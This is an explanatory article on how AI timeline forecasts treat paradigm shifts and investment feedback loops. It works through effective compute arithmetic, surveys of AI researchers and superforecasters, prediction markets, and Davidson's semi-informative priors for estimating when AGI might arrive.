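# How AI timeline forecasts account for paradigm shifts and investment feedback loops

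## What a timeline forecast is, and where new methods and money enter it

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The level that gets the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a human can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated a date for something similar in 1988, and academics, forecasting groups and the heads of AI companies now often publish new dates. Nearly all of these forecasts depend on two unknowns: whether AGI needs a new method, and how long commercial success will keep funding more chips and researchers.

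A careful forecast is a probability distribution rather than a single year. It gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each date, and forecasters usually summarize it with a few percentiles. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland put the full automation of coding at mid-2027 for the 10th percentile, mid-2032 for the median and 2085 for the 90th. (The group has since moved its dates much earlier.) The distribution is very lopsided, with the 10th percentile five years before the median and the 90th more than fifty years after it. Quoting only the median leaves out that long tail, which contains most of the scenarios where a necessary method is missing or funding collapses.

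The date also depends on the milestone. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave a date of around 2030 or 2031 for AI that fully automates AI research and development, and around 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job. Yet he also expects the wait between the two to be probably under a year. These numbers are compatible if the wait is usually short but occasionally very long, because the long cases make the second median later. Wording alone can shift the date even more. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Some groups have largely dropped the word AGI for this reason. The AI Futures Project instead forecasts dates for an Automated Coder (a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs), a Superhuman AI Researcher (AI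 can replace the best human AI researchers) and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks).

### The inputs, and effective compute

Most quantitative forecasts are based on the money, chips, researchers, data and methods that go into AI. Money and chips combine into training computation, the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to produce a model. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review by a careers charity, puts the historical growth of training computation at a little over fourfold a year. Each year, spending grew about 2.5 times, chips became about 1.3 times faster, and engineers gained another factor of about 1.3 by fitting chips better to AI work. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the combined 4.2-fold growth came from people deciding to spend more.

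Researchers and data contribute in a different way, through algorithmic progress, which means improving methods and data so that a given capability needs less computation. The name is a bit misleading. Most of the gain may come from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

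Forecasters put the two channels into one number, effective compute:

effective compute = training computation × algorithmic gain since a base year

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations. 80,000 Hours uses yearly growth factors of four for training compute and three for the efficiency of methods. At those rates, the company can use 16 times as many operations two years later, and the new methods need only a ninth as many operations as the old ones for the same performance. Effective compute has grown 16 × 9 = 144 times, or 12 times a year, so the new model should perform like one trained by the old methods with 144 times the original computation.

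The threefold yearly gain from better methods is a much less certain figure than the fourfold growth in computation. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying the two figures is also a problem, because it assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. In experiments from the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Where that happens, part of the apparent gain from better methods comes from spending more and would fade if spending slowed, so the effects of new methods and money are already mixed together in the figures a forecast starts from.

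### Four ways to account for a new method

A paradigm shift is a change in the basic method of building AI, rather than an improvement to the current method. The most frequently mentioned candidate is the world model, a learned internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Some researchers propose it as the route to AGI.

What counts as a paradigm shift is subjective. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post arguing that the need for a new method would not mean AGI is far off, lists six landmarks in the development of current systems: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. 80,000 Hours divides recent progress into new "drivers", which appear every one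 or two years, and more fundamental advances, which come about once a decade. A forecaster who counts the drivers as shifts will expect several more by 2030, while one who counts only the fundamental advances might expect none.

The least laborious treatment is to leave past shifts inside the trend. If a line on a graph stayed straight while new methods came and went, extending it assumes that new ones will keep arriving at the old rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, makes this point when he calls some substantial advances "already priced in". The usual line is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In September 2026 the best models managed three-hour tasks 80% of the time, by 80,000 Hours' account, and the horizon was doubling every four months. A month of work is about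 167 hours, so:

log₂(167 ÷ 3) ≈ 5.8 doublings; 5.8 × 4 months ≈ 23 months, or August 2028

Before 2024 the doubling time was seven months, and the same calculation with that figure gives early 2030. Reasoning models arrived in between, so a shift that many people would call moderate made the date in this calculation about a year and a half earlier. Extending a trend accounts for shifts only if they don't change the trend's growth rate.

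A forecaster can instead give the shift a hazard rate, the chance that it happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. If large shifts come about once a decade, a hazard of 10% a year gives:

chance of at least one within five years = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

That rate is based on a handful of events. Instead of estimating it, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, the chance that something that has lasted T years will end within the next t years is t ÷ (T + t). The transformer was nine years old, so the chance of something equally important within three years is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. Astral Codex Ten concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should take the next few years seriously.

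I'd be careful with the last step.

It holds only if a single shift is enough. If AGI needs two, the 41% above drops to about 8%. Getting the most out of a new method also takes time, as it did in the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. The post argues that most of those years went to scaling up, and that companies now own the chips to scale a new method quickly. That is plausible, but it makes the speed of the next shift depend on past investment.

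Other forecasters treat a shift as a change in the computation AGI needs. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has this structure: investment and chip prices yield physical computation, algorithmic progress converts it into effective compute, and the user compares the result with a requirement. Suppose the requirement is 10,000 times today's effective compute, which grows 12 times a year, and a new method then cuts the requirement a hundredfold:

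log 10,000 ÷ log 12 ≈ 3.7 years; log 100 ÷ log 12 ≈ 1.9 years

The 10,000 and the hundredfold cut are invented for the example, and nobody knows the true requirement. Forecasters have inferred it from the human brain and from time horizons. More recently, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* inferred it from how much AI speeds up programmers. If effective compute grew only threefold a year, the same discovery would save 4.2 years instead of 1.9, so a new method saves more time when slowing investment holds back compute growth. A forecaster who lowers the requirement to account for a new method would count it twice by also including it in algorithmic progress.

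The remaining option is to use judgement. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, wrote that present systems do not keep learning on the job and need far more data than people do, and that these weaknesses might matter. He considered modelling new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the trend's slope, but did not. After weighing these and other doubts, he kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides. This is a reasonable way to handle something nobody can measure, but readers cannot tell how many years of the spread came from each doubt.

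### Two feedback loops

Money enters through an investment loop in which better AI earns revenue and attracts capital, and companies spend that money on chips and researchers to make AI better still. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of frontier AI at about $100 billion a year and the cost of a training run far larger than GPT-4's at about $10 billion, so sales could already cover it. A further hundredfold increase would cost trillions and would need customers who spend enough to cover it.

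In the research automation loop, AI does part of AI research, which produces better AI, which does more of the research. A company could run this loop without selling anything, using chips it already owns and a model it never releases. The loop could therefore run much faster than one that has to wait for power stations and chip factories. There are signs that it has started. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from an investigation by the evaluation group METR that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its previous rate.

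That figure is for progress as a whole and is easily confused with uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up one kind of work, such as coding. Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster, because experiments still need computation and someone still has to choose which ones to run.

The need for computation also links the loops. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on computation also leads to better algorithms, and in their model automating research cannot produce runaway progress without more chips. Kokotajlo leans the other way, expecting that heavily automated research would soon find the missing paradigms as well. If he is right, new methods come partly from the research loop, and it is a mistake to give their arrival a fixed hazard rate.

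A forecast contains a feedback loop only if some of its inputs respond to progress. Such inputs are called endogenous and are calculated inside the model, while exogenous inputs are fixed in advance by the forecaster. Spending on training, for example, is exogenous if the forecaster sets it at $10 billion this year and $25 billion next year, because the success or failure of the AI in the model won't change those figures. It is endogenous if the forecaster sets it at a tenth of the previous year's revenue, because the budget then rises and falls with revenue. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model combines the two, with computation and staff projected in advance and AI's effect on the speed of research calculated inside the model. Switching only the computation and staff projections to slower growth delayed the forecast date for a superhuman coder by about a year.

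### Why both are hard to predict

Paradigm shifts are few, and people recognise them late. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in autumn 2024, when many commentators thought progress was stalling. It was April 2026 before Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. A forecaster who waited for that evidence would have used the old, slower trend for a year and a half, but revising the trend after every exciting release would often have led to overestimates of progress.

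Investment poses a different problem because it depends on expectations about AI itself. Companies commit money to data centres years before the centres earn anything, so this year's spending reflects what investors think AI will be able to do in 2028. Such expectations can be self-fulfilling, since optimistic investors fund the progress they predict and doubtful ones slow it by withholding money. Revenue is a partial check on these expectations because customers pay for what the systems do now. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and twofold or less for later ones. By the end of September, according to 80,000 Hours, frontier AI revenue was growing at 5.5 times a year.

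## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The simplest way to forecast when AGI will arrive is to ask people who know the field. Surveys don't require estimates of computation or revenue, because each respondent weighs such factors privately and reports only a year or a probability. If respondents weigh them well, their answers already account for new methods and changes in investment, although nobody can see how much either contributed. Ten years of surveys offer several ways to test whether the answers do account for both.

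### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to about 18,500 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 (15%) replied. This was the third round, after similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

Respondents dated two milestones that sound nearly the same. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor when machines can do that for every occupation. Only feasibility counts, so it makes no difference whether companies actually use the machines. These are the combined forecasts from each round:

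| Milestone | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the 50% dates from the tasks and occupations versions of the 2023 question are 69 years apart. Before answering the occupations version, people estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and tried to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may have thought about physical work only when they read about occupations. Only people who got the tasks version were instructed to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

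A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years for the tasks milestone) and supplied the probabilities. The first group gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 17 years. For the second group, the figure was 34 years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave the two equal weight.

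The 2047 date is therefore a blend, and it is not the median of the respondents' own dates. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Averaging probabilities rather than years keeps a few answers of "never" from making the date infinite. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. Other reasonable choices would produce a different curve from the same answers.

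The changes between rounds are more informative than the dates themselves. The transformer appeared in 2017, a year after the first round, yet by 2022 the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task was only one year earlier. It then became 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are both transformers. Most researchers seem to have revised their dates when the products became impressive, several years after the change of method that made them possible. The small change by 2022 could also mean that respondents in 2016 already expected an advance as important as the transformer, but the jump in 2023 makes that hard to believe.

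Their near-term forecasts moved much less. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both of the last two rounds, the average date moved one year earlier, though the dates for 11 tasks moved later.

### Progress with half the money

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contains the closest thing to a survey measurement of investment's effect on AI progress. AI Impacts, the research group that ran all three rounds, asked respondents to imagine that one input to AI research had been smaller in the past, over a decade in most versions, and to estimate how much less AI capabilities would have progressed.

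| What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort, such as 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000 | 25% |
| Half as much funding in universities and industry, such as $10 million a year for a typical lab instead of $20 million | 35% |
| Half as much effort to enlarge training datasets and make them available | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms, such as conceptual insights half as often | 50% |
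| Computing costs that fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |

Taken literally, the funding answer is large. Suppose half the money really does leave 65% of the progress, and the same holds in future. The 2022 respondents expected to wait 37 years for machines that can do every task, and that wait would grow by two decades:

37 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 57 years

But the rows describe different kinds of cut. Halving the funding makes the budget half as large throughout, while the last row roughly halves the rate at which computing gets cheaper. That shortfall compounds, so by the end a dollar buys only a quarter as much computation as it did in reality. This difference could be enough to put computing at the top.

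A permanently halved budget is also a mild setback when budgets are growing fast. Spending on training runs has grown about 2.5 times a year, by 80,000 Hours' figures, so a company with half the money would match its rival's current spending about nine months later:

log 2 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 0.76 years

What worries forecasters is that the growth might stop, and AI Impacts did not ask about that.

The answers are not very stable either. When Grace and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023, cheaper computing again came first, but algorithms dropped from joint second to the bottom along with researcher effort. Suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some had misunderstood the question. The most reliable result is that respondents thought every input mattered substantially, contrary to the common view that cheap computing drove nearly all progress.

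The surveys also cover the research automation loop, but only for the period after high-level machine intelligence exists. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of its arrival and an 80% chance within thirty. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 29% of respondents thought the argument for such a speed-up was likely to be broadly correct and 47% thought it unlikely, with the rest in between. These answers don't help much in forecasting the date of AGI, which depends on how much AI speeds up research beforehand.

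### Whether current methods are enough

The most quoted survey figure on paradigm shifts comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. For a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, 67% of them mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. The wording covers all current approaches, not only language models.

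The 76% is probably a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). If the share for AGI was in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered. Those people may also have had stronger opinions about AGI than those who skipped the topic.

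Many respondents seem to have had new symbolic methods in mind, which use explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. Sixty-two percent estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

None of this gives a date. The chance of AGI by 2035, for instance, has two parts:

P(AGI by 2035) = P(current methods suffice) × P(by 2035 if they do) + P(they do not) × P(by 2035 if they do not)

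AAAI's question covers only whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, so researchers who give the same answer can have very different timelines. Two researchers could both put a 20% chance on current methods being enough, and a 70% chance on AGI by 2035 if they are. If they are not, one researcher might expect a new method to take decades and put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10%, while the other might expect a replacement soon and put it at 50%. Their overall probabilities of AGI by 2035 would then be 22% and 54%.

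0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22%

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 54%

Both belong to the 76%, and one of them thinks AGI by 2035 is more likely than not.

"Scaling up" is also ambiguous. AI companies enlarge their models and change their methods at the same time, so a respondent could answer "unlikely" because they think size alone won't be enough. Reasoning models were only a few months old at the time of the survey, and people would disagree about whether their successors are a current approach at larger scale or a new approach.

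### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

More recent views come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since June 2025. The panel includes experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists), members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, who earned that name through unusually accurate forecasts in geopolitical tournaments (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

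Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports AGI forecasts that the panelists made that April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

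The assumption makes a considerable difference. The experts' medians were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and to remove the condition each has to shrink by a fifth:

0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039; 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050; 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065

The overall chance then passes 50% in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

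The definition of the milestone also makes the forecast date later. A model that a company keeps for internal use would not count, and a single profession that is hard to automate could delay AGI by years, as could a panel that is slow to agree. This explains some of the gap with the AI Futures Project, which now expects AI to be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027, but it can hardly explain all of it.

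Panelists have also forecast investment, but separately. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey wave from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the world's very large data centers to draw 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, or growth of about 17% a year. These centers are used for much besides AI, and newer chips get more computation from each watt, so AI computation could grow considerably faster than power use. Still, it would be hard to keep quadrupling the computation of training runs until 2030 on so little extra power. The median expert apparently expected investment to slow down, which would fit a late date for AGI. The published medians don't show whether the panelists who expected the least construction also gave the latest dates. In their written reasons, some panelists called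 the construction boom a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue.

In the 2026 wave the institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary gives no results for that question. A better design would ask for the date under stated conditions, such as investment halving next year or no new method appearing by 2030. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small trial of this design for the research automation loop. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to forecast how much AI progress would accelerate and how society would change in several hypothetical scenarios. Eighteen people are too few for firm numbers, but their answers at least link each scenario to the effects they expect from it.

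### Whether the answers already allow for new methods and money

Survey respondents can only account for developments they know about. In October 2023, OpenAI had not yet released the first reasoning model, and few academics could have known how much AI companies planned to spend. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect progress. Superforecasters may not predict spending any better. A commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* called their 2022 forecasts of computation "very wrong".

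Even if respondents do consider funding, the surveys are too imprecise to show it, because changes in question wording shift the date by similar or larger amounts. By the rough calculation above, halving the funding would delay the date by about 20 years. Switching between fixed years and fixed probabilities in the question moves it by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it by 69.

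An early question to the panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and made respondents choose among the three. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, criticized the lack of a "none of these" option. Critics also objected that the institute had presented predictions of how the panel would vote as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. A forecaster could expect 20% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario while thinking that scenario almost impossible. The institute then revised its report, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

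Survey results also depend on who responds. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as the average invitee to take part in the 2023 survey. This probably biased the results little, since citation counts had no significant effect on the forecast dates. However, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. If a conference attracted more authors from Asia, its survey could therefore produce an earlier forecast even if nobody had changed their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, a blog post that follows individual forecasters instead, gives this as a reason to distrust changes in an average.

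The strongest evidence against these surveys is that respondents have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. The 2023 respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025 the panel's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of those problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Different people answered the two questions, and the 2023 question was stricter because it allowed no human input after the initial instruction. Even so, the gap suggests that 27 years already seemed long to experts by 2025.

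Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, provide clearer cases. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three of them. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that the model had solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, so the error is less dramatic than it sounds.

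The panel may have done better on time horizons. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, when the record was 1.5 hours. Before the survey had even closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Yet 80,000 Hours still put the best models at about three hours in September, so the year-end forecast may turn out close. For eight-hour tasks the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. At the recent doubling time of four months, the horizon would get there much sooner:

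log₂(8 ÷ 3) × 4 months ≈ 6 months, or about March 2027

A 2030 date makes sense only if the trend is about to slow sharply. The experts may have had a good reason to expect that, such as a shortage of money or the limits of current methods, but the date alone doesn't show whether they did or were just cautious out of habit.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that almost all the individual forecasters it tracked who changed their AGI date in 2025 moved it later, and all who changed it between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters who had fully allowed for the ups and downs of AI would not all shift in the same direction in response to news.

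Prediction markets respond faster, because traders can change a price within minutes. Over long periods, however, the price is a poor guide to the probability. Suppose traders see a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. If the exchange pays no interest, a contract that pays $1 in 14 years is worth about 35 cents to them:

0.60 ÷ 1.04¹⁴ ≈ 0.35

Traders in prediction markets have to guess how the exchange will interpret "AGI", and those who expect AGI to transform the economy have little reason to tie up money until it arrives. Users of forecasting platforms such as Metaculus submit probabilities without staking money, but they still have to guess how "AGI" will be interpreted.

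Surveys still have advantages. The average of many rough guesses can be accurate when the errors point in different directions, though not when nearly everyone underestimates the pace of progress. A large sample also includes researchers who would never publish a forecast, whereas people who do publish one tend to find the subject urgent. Repeating a question with the same wording can reveal a change of opinion even when the wording biases the answers. In 2023, respondents given fixed years gave later dates than the other respondents, but they still expected a shorter wait (34 years) than the combined forecast of 2022 (37 years), so the shift toward earlier dates was real.

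A standing panel can provide more information because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation across the first three. As short-range questions resolve, the institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters and examine their predictions on the questions still open.

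## Treating the arrival of AGI as a chance event: Davidson's 2021 prior

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a forecast that left out almost all the knowledge about AI that survey respondents draw on. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field. Once a year, this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson then calculated how likely this person should think AGI is in the years ahead.

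Statisticians call this kind of estimate a prior, a probability to start from before looking at more specific evidence. Davidson defines AGI as AI that performs as well as any human and costs no more. His main forecast is the probability of AGI by the end of 2036. According to a footnote in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published by Coefficient Giving (the foundation's new name), that date allows a comparison with a 2016 forecast by the foundation's then chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, who gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance within 20 years.

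Davidson treats the discovery of new methods as a matter of chance. Any year of research might produce the last breakthrough AGI needs, so the calculation does not require knowing which breakthroughs are missing.

### From Laplace's rule to Davidson's

Suppose each year of research is a trial that produces AGI with a fixed but unknown probability p. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of success after n failures, as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the trials began. Between 1956 and the end of 2020, 64 trials had failed, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

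The rule gives implausibly high probabilities when no trials have yet taken place (n = 0). In 1956, it would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. If each trial were a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

Davidson kept the imaginary observations but let the forecaster choose how many there are. With s virtual successes and v virtual failures, the chance of success in the first trial is:

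f = s ÷ (s + v)

In technical terms, the forecaster's beliefs about p form a beta distribution, a curve proportional to p^(s−1) × (1 − p)^(v−1). A trial fails with probability 1 − p, so n failures multiply the curve by (1 − p)^n. The result is another beta distribution, with v + n in place of v, and its average is the chance that the next trial succeeds:

s ÷ (s + v + n) = 1 ÷ (1/f + n/s)

The second form follows because s + v equals s/f. With one virtual success, Davidson's usual choice, it becomes 1 ÷ (1/f + n). His best guess for f was 1/300, so after 64 failures the chance for 2021 was:

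1 ÷ (300 + 64) ≈ 0.27%

For a longer period, the forecaster multiplies the yearly chances of failure, and nearly everything cancels:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

The chance of success by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%. In general, the chance of success within the next k trials is k ÷ (1/f + n + k − 1).

Sixty-four years of failure lowered the yearly chance of AGI only from 0.33% to 0.27%, because that many failures in a row are likely when the odds are 1 in 300 a year. Davidson concluded that this record is a poor reason to think AGI is very unlikely soon. Within his framework, a forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% must have thought from the start that it would probably take many centuries.

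The more virtual successes the prior includes, the more slowly failures lower the estimate. If f is 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the yearly chance to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson found the drop to 1/200 more reasonable, because nobody in 1956 could have been so sure of the odds that a century of failure would barely change their estimate.

The same formula shows a weakness in Lindy's Law, which gave a 25% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within three years. Davidson's counterexample is a building that has stood for a month. Lindy's Law predicts that it will last about another month, but buildings usually stand for years. If an advance like the transformer had a one-in-ten chance in the first year, and nine years have passed without one, Davidson's formula gives a chance of 3 ÷ (10 + 9 + 2), or about 14%, over the next three years.

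### Choosing the odds for the first year

Davidson chose f by looking at how often comparable things have happened. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, then allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. An f of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years of trying.

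Davidson's other comparisons pointed to somewhat higher values or set upper limits. By his count, only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions transformed work and society as AGI might, which suggested an f below 1/130. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build about ten other transformative technologies, and he expected fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to succeed within a decade, which suggested an upper limit of 1/100. Mathematicians solve notable conjectures at a rate of about 1/170 a year, but he doubted that AGI is much like a conjecture.

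Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He considered his arguments for it weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### Counting effort instead of years

If each calendar year is a trial, a year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand work on AI. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. Each further 1% takes more work than the last, which allows for diminishing returns.

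He kept f tied to the calendar version. The number of American researchers had grown by about 4.3% a year since 1930, so he assumed that a field growing at that rate gets one ordinary year of progress per calendar year. For AI he preferred a growth rate of 11%, taken from the number of published papers because he found no good headcount. Each calendar year of AI research is then worth about two and a half ordinary ones:

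log 1.11 ÷ log 1.043 ≈ 2.5

The 64 years of failure become 159 ordinary years and the next 16 become 40. The chance by 2036 is:

40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 39) ≈ 8%

Faster growth nearly doubles the estimate, even though it also adds to the past failures. The calendar version does not reach 8% until about 2052, so the extra researchers bring that date forward by 16 years. A sudden surge would raise the estimate further. If AI research had grown at the ordinary rate until 2020 and only then sped up to 11%, the chance would be 40 ÷ (300 + 64 + 39), or about 10%.

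For computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson used data from image recognition to compare computation with research. Over seven years in which total researcher-years roughly doubled, better methods cut the computation needed for a standard test 44-fold, which is the same as halving it about five and a half times. He therefore equated five doublings of computation with one doubling of researcher-years. On that scale, a tenfold increase in computation counts for as much as about 11 ordinary years.

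Davidson started from what $1 could buy in 1956 and ended with OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. That increase amounts to about 193 ordinary years of failure. He expected computation to become 100 times cheaper by 2036, which adds 22 ordinary years of trials. Spending would add the rest:

| Most expensive training run by 2036 | Ordinary years added by cheaper chips | Ordinary years added by spending | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
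|---|---|---|---|
| $4.6 million (no increase) | 22 | 0 | 4% |
| $100 million | 22 | 15 | 7% |
| $100 billion | 22 | 47 | 12% |

The last two rows closely match Davidson's own results of 7% and 13%. The row without an increase applies the same arithmetic to a case he did not report. Additional spending alone triples the estimated chance of AGI, and the calculation doesn't require specifying what discoveries the $100 billion would fund.

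Davidson's model takes both spending figures as fixed inputs. He noted that $100 billion is plausible only if earlier systems turn out promising and profitable, but he gave the two figures roughly equal weight instead of making spending respond to progress. The investment loop therefore influenced his choice of figures but is not part of the calculation. He later raised his central computation-based estimate to 15%, mainly by adding estimates of the computation performed by the human brain and by evolution.

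### From 1% to 18%

Davidson's overall estimate combines the three kinds of trial with some weight on AGI being impossible. These are the main inputs for his low, central and high cases:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the first calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Year from which failures count | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
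| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Most expensive training run by 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The weights are only starting values, because failure is stronger evidence against some assumptions than others. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to an f of 1/100 and an f of 1/1,000. The chance of 64 straight failures is 61% under the first and 94% under the second, so by 2020 the weights should have shifted to about 39% and 61%.

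The most important input is f. When each trial is a calendar year, increasing f from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%. The starting year matters mostly when f is high. Davidson considered starting in 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. The later start removes most of the failed trials, which raises his high estimate for researcher-years from 15% to 25%. With calendar-year trials and an f of 1/300, the same change adds less than one percentage point.

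The central forecast reaches 10% in about 2044 and is still far below 50% in 2100, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the method. (It mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is roughly his calendar-year result for 2036.)

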